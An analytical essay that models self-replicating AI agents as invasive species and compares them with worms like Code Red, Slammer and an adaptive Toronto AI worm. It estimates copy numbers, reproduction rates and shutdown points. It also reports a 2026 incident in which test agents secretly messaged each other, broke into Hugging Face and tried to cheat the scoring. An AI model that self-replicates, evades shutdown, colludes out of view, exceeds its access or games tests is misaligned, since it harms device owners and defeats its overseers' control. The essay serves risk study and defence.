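AI therefore does need energy, but the claim that it doesn't is partly right. A caterpillar dies when it runs out of food, whereas a copy that loses power only stops. Its weights and notes stay on the disk, and it can start again when the power returns. Invasive plants are similarly hard to clear, because their seeds can lie in the soil for years after the last visible plant has gone. Removing a population of copies means wiping the devices as well as switching them off.

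Energy use also doesn't determine how fast a copy reproduces. The boxes use about 20 times as much energy per token as the three V100 chips, yet they are more than 250 times slower. Their chips and memory limit their speed, so more electricity would not make them faster.

### How many copies could there be?

For copies on seized devices, a first estimate of the carrying capacity is

*K* = *D* / *b*

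where *D* is the number of devices that an agent could take over and *b* is the number each copy needs. 爱范儿 takes the peak size of Kimwolf, two million devices, and 15 boxes per copy, and arrives at about 133,000 copies. Together they would have roughly the computing power of 40 H100s, a type of Nvidia data-centre chip.

At 5 watts each, two million boxes would draw 10 megawatts. Forty H100s, which Nvidia rates at 700 watts each, would draw 28 kilowatts. American data centres used about 4.4 percent of the country's electricity in 2023, according to Tom's Hardware. That is around 20 gigawatts on average, or 2,000 times what the boxes would draw. The population would run out of insecure devices long before it strained the power supply.

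A smaller model would raise *K*. At half a byte per parameter, a common degree of compression, Qwen3.5-9B's weights come to 4.5 gigabytes. Two boxes could hold them, so *K* would be a million.

Ecologists often describe growth towards a ceiling with the logistic equation,

d*N*/d*t* = *rN*(1 − *N*/*K*)

in which a population of *N* individuals grows at nearly its full rate *r* while it is small and slows as it approaches *K*. Starting from one copy, it reaches half of *K* after ln(*K* − 1)/*r*, which for 133,000 copies is about 17 doubling times. If the copies double every three days, in line with Anthropic's estimate, they would need about seven weeks. That is slow for software, but the spongy moth takes four months to double once.

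This assumes that copies survive long enough to reproduce, which is doubtful when each one occupies 15 boxes. 爱范儿 cites a study of infected household devices. When internet providers cut customers off from most of the internet and told them to clean up, 92 percent of the infections were gone within 14 days. Without a notice, 74 percent were gone in the same period. If infections end at a steady rate, the 74 percent figure means that a device has about a 9 percent chance of dropping out each day.

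Suppose that a copy stops as soon as it loses any of its boxes. If each box drops out at rate *m*, a copy on *b* boxes stops at rate *bm*. If an attempt to set up a new copy takes time *T* and succeeds with probability *s*, the reproduction number is

*R* = *s* / (e^(*bmT*) − 1)

because the fraction 1/(e^(*bmT*) − 1) is the average number of attempts that a copy finishes before it stops. For the Gemma model on 15 boxes, *R* is below 0.02 even if every attempt succeeds. Such a population would collapse unless its copies could move a lost box's share of the model to another box. For the Qwen model on two boxes, with success rates from 45 to 84 percent, *R* lies between 0.9 and 3.3. If providers quarantine and notify their customers, it falls to between 0.4 and 1.6.

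These numbers are rough and probably too high, because they leave out the time it takes to find and enter new devices and use success rates from agents that ran on better hardware. Still, they suggest that a population of copies on television boxes would be so close to the line between growth and decline that an ordinary response from internet providers could decide whether it grows or shrinks. According to 爱范儿, Anthropic's researchers also set defenders the goal of pushing *R* below 1. Invasion biologists know this situation from Slow the Spread, which also works without killing every moth.

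### Three kinds of dependence

So far the copies have run on stolen hardware. An agent could also rent computers or use a model that a company runs. Different people could stop it in each case.

On seized devices, that power is divided among owners, internet providers, manufacturers and governments. Owners can unplug a box, but few will know that they should. Internet providers are better placed to notice a copy, since copying several gigabytes of weights and running one model across many boxes both produce unusual traffic. Manufacturers can issue security updates, but makers of $55 boxes have little reason to. Governments can only affect future devices, as the United Kingdom has done by banning default passwords. None of them can stop all the copies at once, which is why Zhou and Freeman stress that such a replicator would have no central point to shut off.

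If an agent runs on rented computers, the cloud company can close its account and delete the machine within minutes. The agent also has to keep paying, so it has to earn or steal money. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found in 2025 that the strongest models did consistently well at obtaining computing power, for example by navigating providers' websites, but struggled to copy themselves onto it and keep their access. But a provider first has to work out which of its customers is an AI agent, and an agent with accounts at five companies would survive until all five had identified it and shut it down.

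The post *Personality self-replicators* describes agents that depend on others even more heavily. Such an agent consists of about 50 kilobytes of text files, which hold its instructions, its memories and a description of its character. The model it uses runs on an AI company's servers, which the agent reaches over the internet. To reproduce, it only needs to copy the files to another computer with a suitable harness and access to a model. The files are more than two million times smaller than the weights that Palisade's larger Qwen agents had to move, so they transfer almost instantly. A small rented machine would be enough to run a copy, or possibly a single television box.

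Such an agent gains this speed by relying on one company, which can stop it by blocking its account. If the company recognises the whole family, it can stop every member at once. Recognising them is again difficult, because their requests may look like those of paying customers. A blocked agent could also switch to another company's model or to an open-weight one. It would keep its memories and instructions, but with a different model it might behave differently enough that "the same agent" is a poor description.

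OpenAI's November 2026 document *Managing frontier AI risk* describes a central switch that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. That is far shorter than any generation time measured so far for an agent that carries its weights. However, the switch covers jobs that OpenAI runs, and nobody has one for an open-weight model on two million television boxes. Even the quarantine that cleared 92 percent of infected devices took two weeks.

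Whether people can shut down an AI agent therefore depends on what it runs on. A population on seized devices would grow slowly and be hard to remove, while one that relies on a company's model could grow very fast and disappear in an afternoon. Agents could also combine these arrangements, for instance by using a company's model while they can and keeping open weights on a few seized machines as a backup.

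### Rats, mice and bedbugs

Dependence on things that people make doesn't set AI agents apart from invaders either. House mice and brown rats have travelled the world in ships and cargo, and in cold regions many populations survive the winter only because people heat buildings and store food. Bedbugs live in bedrooms and feed mainly on the people who sleep there. People could in theory get rid of all three by giving up houses, but they won't, so the animals' dependence on houses protects them. Copies on household devices would be similarly protected, because nobody is going to switch off the internet to remove them.

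This dependence does make the animals vulnerable where people can act on it. St Kilda, a group of islands off Scotland, had its own form of house mouse, which died out within a few years after the last permanent residents left in 1930. The islands' field mice, which didn't rely on houses, are still there. In Alberta, Canada, brown rats have trouble surviving the winter away from buildings. Since the 1950s the province has kept itself almost free of them by inspecting farms along its eastern border and killing the rats it finds.

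Mice need people for food and shelter but make their own bodies from the grain they steal, whereas a copy of an AI agent can't turn electricity into processors. Hermit crabs are a closer match, since they live in shells that snails have made, and in many places a shortage of empty shells limits their numbers. The carrying capacity for AI agents likewise depends on what people manufacture, plug in and throw away. If shops stopped selling insecure television boxes tomorrow, that capacity would shrink over the following years as the old boxes broke, however well the copies were doing.

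### Would a replicator spare its hosts?

If AI agents can't make their own hardware, they would seem to have good reason to keep people alive, because processors wear out and replacing them takes chip factories, mines, power stations and many workers. Elad Gil relies on this when he argues that an AI that killed everyone would perish too. According to Tom's Hardware, in mid-2026 two of the largest memory makers had sold their whole year's output of the fast memory that AI chips use, large transformers took three to five years to arrive, and new grid connections took three to seven. An agent that destroyed this industry could not quickly rebuild it.

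Biologists make a similar argument about parasites, which usually need a living host to spread, but it is only partly true. In 1950 Australia released the myxoma virus to control its invasive rabbits. The first strain killed more than 99 percent of the rabbits it infected, many of them before mosquitoes could carry the virus to others. Within a few years milder strains had largely replaced it. Selection favoured them because their hosts lived longer and passed on more virus, but the most common of them still killed 70 to 95 percent of infected rabbits.

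For the same reason, AI agents' dependence on the power grid doesn't guarantee that they will take care of it. The population as a whole needs a working grid, but no single copy loses much by being careless with it. A copy that overloads a hospital's computers gains the processing time, while the other copies share any resulting damage. Unlike a virus, an agent that plans could foresee the consequences and hold back. Copies with the same weights might all decide to do so, or they might all make the same mistake.

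Automation could end host dependence, as Gil expects. Memory shortages and long waits for transformers suggest that this would take many years with today's industry, but much of the delay comes from a shortage of factories and skilled workers, which capable robots would help relieve. Host dependence is a reason to expect restraint only while it lasts, so it is least reassuring about the most capable systems.

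Most harm falls far short of extinction. The spongy moth depends on trees, and in more than 150 years it has come nowhere near wiping out the oaks it feeds on, but it has still stripped whole forests bare and killed many of their trees. Similarly, a population of agents on household devices could do a great deal of harm to the devices' owners without damaging the power stations.

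## Blind and planned spread: old computer worms and the Toronto worm

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine without human help. Worms spread over the same networks as AI agents and depend on the same human-built hardware, but until recently none could plan. Each repeated a procedure its author had fixed in advance. Comparing AI agents with these older worms is therefore a better way to find out what planning adds than comparing them with moths, which differ from AI agents in almost every other way too.

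### Three worms that could not plan

Code Red exploited a flaw in Microsoft's web server software, for which Microsoft had released a patch on 26 June 2001. *Code-Red*, by Moore, Shannon and claffy, reconstructs the worm's spread from the traffic that reached a large block of mostly unused internet addresses. The first version, which appeared on 12 July, spread slowly because a programming mistake made every copy work through the same list of addresses, so new copies mostly tried machines that earlier ones had already tried. A week later, a corrected version appeared that made a different random list for each copy. It infected more than 359,000 machines in under 14 hours, at a peak rate of 2,000 a minute.

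Then it stopped, because its author had programmed it to spread only until the 19th of each month and to attack a White House website from the 20th. It started spreading again on 1 August and infected about 275,000 machines that day. This time new infections peaked in the early afternoon and then fell as the worm ran short of vulnerable machines. Moore and colleagues attribute the lower total to patching. But despite heavy news coverage of the expected second outbreak, only 32 percent of the machines infected in July had the patch when August began. The share rose to 64 percent after the worm returned.

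Slammer, also called Sapphire, spread much faster. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) found that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds in the first minute, compared with about every 37 minutes for Code Red. Within ten minutes, Slammer infected at least 75,000 machines, over 90 percent of those it could infect. The program was 376 bytes, about the length of a short paragraph of text, and each copy sent itself to random addresses as fast as its connection allowed, about 4,000 times a second on average. With 75,000 vulnerable machines among 4.3 billion possible addresses, a copy would hit one about once every 57,000 tries, or every 14 seconds. That implies a doubling time of roughly ten seconds, close to the measured 8.5.

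After about three minutes, the copies were producing so much traffic that they slowed each other's spread. Many network operators began blocking the worm within an hour. This reduced congestion but protected hardly any machines, because the worm had already reached nearly all the machines it could infect.

Conficker appeared in November 2008 and exploited a Windows flaw that Microsoft had just patched. In January 2009, a third of all machines still lacked the patch. Early that year, an industry working group cut most infected machines off from the worm's creators, but the worm could still spread without them. Dark Reading's *Conficker Dead -- Long Live Conficker* puts infections a year later at well over six million machines. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) tracked the worm in 62 countries and found that infections typically peaked in the last weeks of 2010.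 Every patch had been available for well over a year by then and no particular event coincided with the peak, so the worm had apparently run out of vulnerable machines.

| Outbreak | Machines infected | Speed | What ended or slowed its growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code Red, July 2001 | over 359,000 | doubled every 37 minutes | its author's stop date |
| Code Red, August 2001 | about 275,000 | most of them within a day | a shortage of vulnerable machines |
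| Slammer, January 2003 | at least 75,000 | doubled every 8.5 seconds | congested networks, then a shortage of vulnerable machines |
| Conficker, from November 2008 | well over 6 million | peaked after about two years | a shortage of vulnerable machines |

All three worms grew roughly as the logistic equation predicts, with *K* as the number of machines that have the flaw. A random attempt produces a new copy only if it hits a vulnerable machine that doesn't have one yet, and such machines become rarer as the worm spreads. Populations of organisms level off for the same reason, since each individual uses up food or space that others need. An AI agent also uses up the machines it takes over, so its numbers should level off too, though planning may change how many copies it reaches.

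### How long infections last

Conficker declined far more slowly than it grew. In the median country the number of infected machines fell by 37 percent a year, halving about every year and a half. After six years nearly a million machines still carried the worm, though its creators had abandoned it. Several countries had set up national centres to help people clean their computers, but Asghari and colleagues found no sign that infections fell faster there. The clean-up seemed even slower than the replacement of computers running Windows XP.

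Infections on household devices can disappear much faster. In the study that 爱范儿 cited for the television boxes, 74 percent of infections were gone after two weeks even when nobody notified the owner. This is likely in part because much of the malware on such devices exists only in working memory, so a restart removes it. A restart also removed Code Red, although an unpatched machine could catch it again within hours. Conficker survived restarts and switched off Windows updates and several antivirus products. An AI agent that stores its weights and notes on disk would also survive restarts, so its copies might last longer than the two-week figure suggests.

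Neglected machines also pick up more than one infection. In late 2014, Asghari and colleagues found Conficker at about 15 percent of the IP addresses where they saw GameoverZeus, a newer and more dangerous piece of malware. The exact overlap is uncertain because machines can share addresses and addresses change, but the owner of a machine that has carried a known worm for six years would probably overlook an AI agent too.

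### The Toronto worm

In 2026 Guan, Blanchard and colleagues at the University of Toronto, the Vector Institute and the University of Cambridge built a worm that works out a separate approach for each machine. The worm, described in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, uses an open-weight language model from 2025 that is small enough to run on a single data-centre processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. The researchers wrote a harness that gives the model technical information it hasn't learned, without retraining the model. They left out features that would have made the worm harder to detect.

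The worm is designed to run its model on processors it has taken over. Copies on weaker machines send their prompts to one of these processors, which lets the worm spread even to small household and industrial devices. These copies are less independent than Palisade's, because they can't reason unless they can reach a machine that runs the model.

Guan and colleagues released the worm 15 times, for seven days each, on an isolated network of 33 virtual machines set up to resemble a company network. The machines ran various versions of Linux and Windows, and each had at least one planted weakness of a kind common in real networks. Across the 15 runs, the worm made 954 attempts on individual machines. It correctly identified the weakness in 785 attempts, took full control in 346 of those, and set up a working copy in 306, or 32 percent of all attempts.

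On average, the worm copied itself to 20.4 of the 33 machines, or 62 percent, and the longest line of descent was about five generations. It took full control of 23.1 machines, or 70 percent of the network. The paper reports this as 73.8 percent of the network, but that figure is 23.1 divided by the 31.3 weaknesses the worm identified, not by the 33 machines.

Taking control was the weakest stage. In two thirds of the failures there, the model had identified the vulnerability and picked a suitable approach but made mistakes in carrying it out. A model that coded better but planned no better would avoid many of these errors. The 88 percent success rate at the copying stage depended heavily on tools the researchers wrote. The model kept making mistakes when it had to install itself from scratch, so the tools handled the routine parts and the model dealt with whatever went wrong.

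The Toronto worm's infections rose in a roughly straight line at first, then slowed as the remaining machines proved difficult to infect. Slammer and Code Red grew exponentially, but a network of 33 machines leaves little room for exponential growth. Competition for processors may also have slowed the copies, because the researchers served them all from a shared pool in order to run several networks at once. The main experiment therefore did not test whether the worm could start its own model on a processor it had taken, but in a separate test it did so in 22 of 32 attempts. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that a worm starting with a single processor might spread more slowly than theirs did.

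Even with the shared pool, the Toronto worm spread slowly. It produced five generations in seven days, or at most about 33 hours per generation, compared with 54 minutes in Palisade's chain and 14 seconds between one Slammer infection and the next.

### A higher ceiling

The Toronto worm spread more slowly than Slammer but could infect machines that had hardly anything in common. A worm written for one of the planted flaws would have infected only the machines with that flaw, perhaps one or two of the 33. In the logistic equation, planning lowered the growth rate *r* and raised the carrying capacity *K*.

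A single patch does less against a worm that can exploit many flaws. One patch made a computer immune to Slammer, and the worm could not have spread if every owner had installed it. Fixing one flaw in the Toronto network would have protected only the few machines that the worm needed that flaw to infect, and it could still have spread to the rest. Even on a single machine, fixing one weakness may leave another.

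Repeated attempts further increase the share of a network that a worm can capture. If every attempt had the same 32 percent chance of success, three attempts per machine would capture 69 percent of a network and five would capture 85 percent. The true figures would be lower because some machines are harder to capture than others, and the hard ones use up most of the attempts. But a second attempt by Slammer on a patched machine was certain to fail, whereas a language model may try a different approach the second time. In the Toronto experiment, other copies often attacked machines that had resisted the first one. This leaves aside how much more the copies could achieve by coordinating.

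Planning may also shorten the time people have to react. Three of the test machines had flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training ended. The worm drew on published security notices and took control in 41 of 67 attempts. Code Red appeared 16 days after the patch for the flaw it exploited, and Slammer about six months after. An agent that needs only days to exploit a newly published flaw would find many more machines unpatched.

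We can't assume the worm would take 62 percent of a real company's network, because every test machine had a weakness and none ran antivirus software or an active firewall. If only one machine in ten had a weakness the worm could use, its success rate would fall from 32 to about 3 percent, and a copy would need around 31 attempts, instead of three, to produce one offspring. The extra attempts would take time and give defenders more chances to notice the worm.

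Scarce targets are a bigger problem for an agent than for a simple worm. Slammer could spread despite missing 57,000 times for every hit because each miss took a fraction of a millisecond. At Palisade's 54 minutes per attempt, the same number of misses would take an agent almost six years, so it has to choose its targets well or leave the search to a simpler program.

### What a moth cannot do

A young spongy moth caterpillar can't control where the wind drops it, and the species compensates by laying many eggs. The Slammer worm spread in much the same way, making thousands of random attempts a second to infect other computers.

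An agent can gather information about a machine before attempting anything, and what it finds there may give it access to another machine. It could also target a particular hospital or power company. Moths make long jumps only when people happen to move their eggs, but an agent could deliberately jump to wherever it expected to do best.

Software spreads without a front whether or not it chooses its targets, because distance matters so little on the internet. Code Red picked its victims blindly and still infected machines all over the world within hours, with 44 percent of them in the United States and 11 percent in Korea. Skellam's formula for the speed of an advancing front fails for both blind and planning worms, so we can't use its failure to tell whether a worm plans.

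Planning also changes who learns from failure. A moth that lays her eggs in a bad place doesn't do better next time, because she dies within days. Her species improves only if moths with better habits leave more descendants. The copies of the first Code Red couldn't improve even in that way, because they all shared the mistake in the address list. The worm took off only after somebody released a corrected version. Slammer also had a flaw, which kept many copies from ever trying large parts of the internet, and nobody corrected it.

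An agent can notice that an approach has failed, work out why, and try a different one minutes later. Some animals learn from failure too, but in a more limited way. A rat that survives fast-acting poison learns to avoid the taste of the bait, which is one reason exterminators prefer poisons that take days to work. So far, small models are unreliable at working out why something failed. Guan and colleagues mention that the models sometimes repeat failed attempts or lose track of information before they need it. A copy's offspring inherit what it learned only if it passes on notes, as Anthropic's agents did.

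An agent can also wait, but so can replicators that don't plan. Spongy moth eggs wait out the winter. CodeRedII, an unrelated worm that used the same flaw as Code Red, did nothing for a day after it infected a machine. Natural selection or a programmer set these delays in advance, whereas an agent could wait for as long as waiting seemed useful and start again when circumstances changed. Moore and colleagues pointed out in 2003 that a better-designed Slammer might have gone quiet after ten minutes and stayed on 75,000 machines for later use, and that many of those machines would then have been impossible to identify.

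A replicator that plans is harder to forecast than one that spreads blindly. A simple model of random spread fitted Slammer's early growth extremely well, because the worm's code and the number of vulnerable machines determined how it spread. An agent's growth rate depends partly on what it decides to do, and it may decide differently once people respond, so a curve that fits its early growth could predict its later growth poorly.

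### How far ahead can agents plan?

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, produces the best-known measure of how long a task AI agents can manage. It gives models tasks, mostly in software, that skilled people have also done, and calculates a "time horizon", which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives horizons of about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. METR's original chart showed horizons doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Newer models have probably gone further, since Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, find that progress remains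 fast but is becoming harder to measure.

As Cotra explains, METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a human, so a model with a 12-hour horizon doesn't necessarily plan 12 hours ahead. A long task may consist of many small steps with immediate feedback, which an agent can complete without planning far ahead. Getting a model to run on a new machine is largely this kind of task. In Palisade's experiment, Opus 4.5 produced a working model in 16 percent of runs and Opus 4.6 in 81 percent. The model with the longer horizon was better at copying, but two models from one company are weak evidence for a general rule.

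The time horizon estimates are also imprecise. Cotra notes that the 12-hour estimate had a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, finds that the doubling time hardly depends on how the data are analysed. But errors in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 12-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 5 to 28 hours. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, calculates that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

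Models do worse when success is hard to check. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares task lengths estimated from benchmarks with data on real work inside AI companies. At an 80 percent success rate, the benchmark estimates are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's.

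This weakness matters for a self-replicating agent, which can easily check whether a new copy responds but must judge whether an intrusion will draw attention in three weeks. It may find out only when somebody shuts it down. Agents are therefore probably worse at foresight, the ability that would most distinguish them from a moth, than METR's time horizons suggest.

METR also measured its longest horizons on leading models, most of which run only on their makers' servers. The Toronto worm used a much weaker model because the model had to fit on hardware that a worm could seize. But if horizons keep doubling every four months, smaller models may not stay that far behind for long.

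### Four decades of malware

The philosopher Maarten Boudry thinks the history of malware is a reason not to worry much about AI agents that escape control. Boudry argues that worms and viruses have been spreading and constantly changing since the 1980s, with billions of machines to attack, and haven't come close to taking over the internet or bringing down civilisation. Some escaped agents may steal computing power unnoticed, but an entire industry would be hunting them. Boudry expects "a permanent arms race, never a decisive victory for either side".

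The strength of this argument by analogy depends on why the earlier worms did so little harm. Guan and colleagues suggest it was because each worm carried a fixed set of attacks, which a fixed set of patches was enough to stop. The Toronto worm had no fixed set of attacks. To the extent that this limitation reduced the harm earlier worms did, their record is poor evidence about agents that adapt to each target.

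Defenders also did less to limit these worms than the argument implies. Code Red's first outbreak ended on a date its creator had chosen, and Slammer and Conficker stopped growing when they ran out of machines to infect. Slammer carried nothing destructive, and Moore and colleagues thought its effects would probably have been far more severe if it had. Conficker's main known use was to sell people fake antivirus software. The harm stayed limited partly because the worms' creators did not attempt more. The attackers behind NotPetya did in 2017, and it caused over $10 billion in damage.

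Boudry could reply that people have always planned malware attacks. Conficker's creators released new versions in response to the working group's countermeasures, and criminals have long tailored attacks to particular companies. These attacks have done a great deal of damage without causing a collapse. The reply has some force, but human planning is expensive, so attackers have had to choose between a tailored attack on a few valuable targets and a crude one on everybody. Guan and colleagues argue that AI removes this trade-off, because a worm that runs its AI model on stolen processors costs its creator nothing extra for each new victim. The record includes both planned attacks and mass attacks, but it offers little evidence about attacks that are both at once.

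The malware record still supports part of Boudry's case. Worms levelled off when they ran out of suitable machines, and so would agents. Agents would probably also face active defenders. Guan and colleagues propose adapting their own worm to find and repair weaknesses, and defenders can run larger models than would fit on a stolen processor. Defenders can also examine their own machines openly, while an intruder is limited to what it can discover.

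In the past, however, defenders struggled to get patches installed, not to find flaws. Patches for Code Red, Slammer and Conficker existed before the worms did, but hundreds of thousands or millions of owners had not installed them. An AI system that writes a patch within an hour of a flaw's discovery helps only the machines that receive the patch. Companies can let such a system install its patches automatically, but it does little for the owner of a $55 television box whose manufacturer may never issue an update.

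## Copies that work together: the Harvard population model

Most of the copies described so far attack machines separately, and each succeeds or fails largely by its own efforts. In *Ecology of AI Agents*, Crawley and Tanaka (2026), of Harvard University and NTT Research, study what happens when copies pool their work. They find that cooperation can produce a strong Allee effect, in which the population dies out below a certain size and takes off above it, even though no single copy has become more capable.

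### Copies that work alone

The model divides time into intervals of length τ, the average duration of one attempt to add copies. Without cooperation, every copy makes its own attempt in each interval. The attempt succeeds with probability *q*, and a success adds κ new copies on average. Meanwhile a fraction μ of the existing copies disappears, because people shut them down or because they run out of money or computing time. A population of *N* copies therefore changes at the rate

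τ d*N*/d*t* = *N*(κ*q* − μ)

The population grows if *q* is greater than μ/κ and shrinks if *q* is smaller. For example, if each success adds one copy (κ = 1) and a fifth of the copies disappear in each interval (μ = 0.2), the population grows only if an attempt has a better than 20 percent chance of success. A copy lasts 1/μ intervals on average and so leaves κ*q*/μ offspring, which makes this the usual condition that the reproduction number must exceed 1.

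Here, a population of ten thousand copies grows or shrinks at the same percentage rate as a population of ten, because gains and losses are both proportional to the population size, *N*.

### How cooperation creates a threshold

In the cooperative version, all *N* copies work on one shared attempt per interval. It succeeds with probability *p*(*N*), and a success adds κ new copies for every copy already there:

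τ d*N*/d*t* = *N*(κ*p*(*N*) − μ)

Now size matters, because a larger group may succeed more often. To work out how much more often, Crawley and Tanaka treat an attempt as a search through a tree of choices, in which each step opens up several possible next steps and most of them lead nowhere. Searching one level deeper multiplies the work by the average number of branches. Crawley and Tanaka assume that each extra level rescues the same share of the attempts that would otherwise have failed. Failures therefore become rarer with depth, but every further reduction costs several times as much work as the last. If *N* copies do *N* times as much useful work as one, the result is

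*p*(*N*) = 1 − (1 − *p*₀)(*N*/*N*₀)^(−β)

where *p*₀ is the success rate of a reference group of *N*₀ copies. The exponent β, which Crawley and Tanaka call the collaboration gain, determines how much additional copies help. Each doubling of the group multiplies the chance of failure by 2^(−β).

The population just holds steady when *p*(*N*) equals μ/κ. Solving for *N* gives the critical size:

*N*_crit = *N*₀ × [(1 − *p*₀)/(1 − μ/κ)]^(1/β)

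In the paper's example, a laboratory tests 16 agents and finds that they succeed 10 percent of the time, but they need a 20 percent success rate to maintain their population. With β at 0.035, the fraction in brackets is 0.9/0.8, or 1.125. Raising it to the power 1/0.035 gives about 28.9, and multiplying that by 16 gives a threshold of about 463 agents. The laboratory might conclude that the model is safe because the 16 agents cannot sustain their population, yet 500 agents running the same model would multiply.

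A population of fewer than 463 copies shrinks, so it can't reach 463 unless somebody launches that many. Invasion biologists would call this a matter of propagule pressure, since a large enough introduction starts above the threshold. AI companies already run populations this large. OpenAI used about 10,000 agents at once on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics, but its published results on how groups of agents perform on security tasks only cover groups of up to 16.

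### How firm is the number 463?

The threshold is extremely sensitive to its inputs. The first row of this table is the paper's example, and each other row changes one value in the same formula.

| Value changed | Critical population |
|---|---|
| None (*p*₀ = 0.10, μ/κ = 0.20, β = 0.035) | 463 |
| β = 0.07 | 86 |
| β = 0.01 | about 2 million |
| *p*₀ = 0.15 | 90 |
| μ/κ = 0.25 | about 2,900 |

Nobody has measured β for the task of setting up new copies. Crawley and Tanaka fitted it to OpenAI's results for groups of 1, 4 and 16 agents on other tasks. On SEC-Bench Pro, which tests whether agents can exploit known software flaws, β was between 0.025 and 0.069, depending on how much reasoning the agents were allowed. On BrowseComp, a test of difficult web searches, it was between 0.113 and 0.328. With the example's other values, the threshold would be about 90 to 1,800 copies based on the security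 results, and 23 to 45 based on the web searches. Each fit uses only three group sizes, and Crawley and Tanaka use the fits only to check that the model isn't inconsistent with the data. They also say that the model can't establish whether any current population is near a threshold.

### The moth's threshold has a different cause

The spongy moth's threshold comes mainly from failure to find mates. Tobin, Robinet and colleagues (2009), in *The role of Allee effects in gypsy moth, Lymantria dispar (L.), invasions*, call the contribution of predators unclear. Robinet, Lance and colleagues (2008), in *Dispersion in time and space affect mating success and Allee effects*, released and recaptured moths to estimate how often males find females that are some distance away or emerge on a different date.

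Mating success rises much faster with the number of males than success in the AI model does with the number of copies. In the moth model of *Optimizing strategies for slowing the spread of invasive species*, males search independently, so the chance that none of *n* males finds a particular female is e^(−λ*n*), where λ measures how easily one male finds her. If 90 percent of females stay unmated, doubling the number of males lowers that share to 81 percent, and having ten times as many lowers it to 35 percent. In the paper's AI example, making the group ten times as large lowers the failure rate only from 90 to 83 percent. Because success rises so slowly with group size in the AI model, a small change in β or in the loss rate shifts the critical size by hundreds or thousands of copies.

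Mating disruption works by lowering λ, which has no counterpart in AI agents because they don't have to find mates. In this respect they are more like bark beetles of the tribe Xyleborini. According to *Biological Strategies of Invasive Bark Beetles and Borers Species*, females of this tribe often mate with a brother before they leave home, so fewer individuals are needed to found a colony. The tribe makes up a much larger share of introduced species than its size would suggest.

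The threshold for other bark beetles does resemble the one in the model. A few mountain pine beetles can't overcome a healthy pine, because its resin drives them out or kills them. If enough of them attack together, the tree's defences fail and they can all breed in it. The Allee effect did not start out as a theory of mating either. In 1932 the ecologists Allee and Bowen found that goldfish in water poisoned with colloidal silver survived longer in a group than alone.

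The moth's threshold is also a density, whereas the AI model's is a number of copies that can work together. Vercken, Kramer and colleagues (2011), in *Critical patch size generated by Allee effect in gypsy moth*, found evidence in records from 1996 to 2008 that a colony's survival depends on its area as well as its density. A few moths that travel far ahead of the others leave potential mates behind, and *The spread of non‐native species* notes that Allee effects can make such long jumps fail. An AI copy on another continent can still work with the others if it can reach them over the internet.

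The counterpart of mating disruption would therefore be to cut the copies off from each other. With the example's values, 1,000 copies that work together succeed 22 percent of the time and grow in number. If they are split into ten separate groups of 100, they succeed 16 percent of the time and shrink in number.

### The Hugging Face incident

The model assumes that agents will cooperate. In July 2026, some agents did so without being told to. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, on tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone. Some had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. While looking for ways to cheat, they found they could leave each other messages in an internal service they all used.

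METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored so they could get a passing score on impossible tasks.

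The agents divided up the work and built on each other's results. One of them handed out hundreds of assignments. Others ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances, because the results would help the rest. METR's investigators noticed no free-riding and think the group reached several milestones that a lone agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even with a very long run. They are less sure how much the coordination helped overall, since the agents never found, in the period METR studied, the general method of cheating they were looking for. They also warn that the AI agents they relied on heavily to read the transcripts may have exaggerated how well the group coordinated.

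Biologists would expect clones to help each other, because a gene for helping can spread through the relatives that carry it. These agents gained no descendants by helping, so that can't explain their cooperation. OpenAI's technical report, published on the same day as METR's, points to training instead. The company had trained the main model involved to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. In rare cases during training, agents had improvised channels of their own, and training then reinforced the habit. Models trained differently might cooperate less readily.

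Neither document reports that an agent started a new copy of a model. The group grew because OpenAI launched more agents on 10 and 11 July and because agents that were already running came across the messages. Crawley and Tanaka count agents recruited this way as additions to a population, so by their definition the group did grow through its own efforts. But the recruits were agents that OpenAI had started, and activity dropped sharply when a large fraction of the agents stopped at once early on 12 July. The lack of reported self-copying is weak evidence that no agent tried it, because METR's investigation covered seven agreed questions and none of them was about self-copying.

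The incident therefore supports the idea that agents will pool their work and that pooling helps with some tasks. It doesn't provide a value for β or show whether a group of agents could replace its losses by making copies.

### When do larger groups really grow faster?

*Can a Mate‐Finding Allee Effect Be Elicited to Help Eradicate Invasive Mammals?* explains how two kinds of Allee effect are related. In a component Allee effect, one part of an individual's success, such as finding a mate, improves as the population grows. This leads to a demographic Allee effect, in which a sparse population shrinks, only if the benefit outweighs the harm from competition between individuals. Shared work could give AI agents a component effect. Whether it also gives them a population threshold depends on what else changes as the group grows, and the basic model holds nearly all of that constant.

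One such assumption is that the reward for a joint success grows with the group, so that 1,000 copies gain ten times as many new copies as 100 would. Crawley and Tanaka imagine a shared gate. Once the group opens it, every copy can set up new ones behind it. A large data centre might work like this, but a television box would not, since it has room for only part of a copy. Suppose instead that each success adds a fixed number of copies. Doubling the group from 16 to 32 then raises the success rate from 10 to 12 percent but cuts each member's expected share of the gain by about 40 percent. Larger groups would grow more slowly per member than smaller ones, the threshold would disappear, and copies would do better to attack such targets separately.

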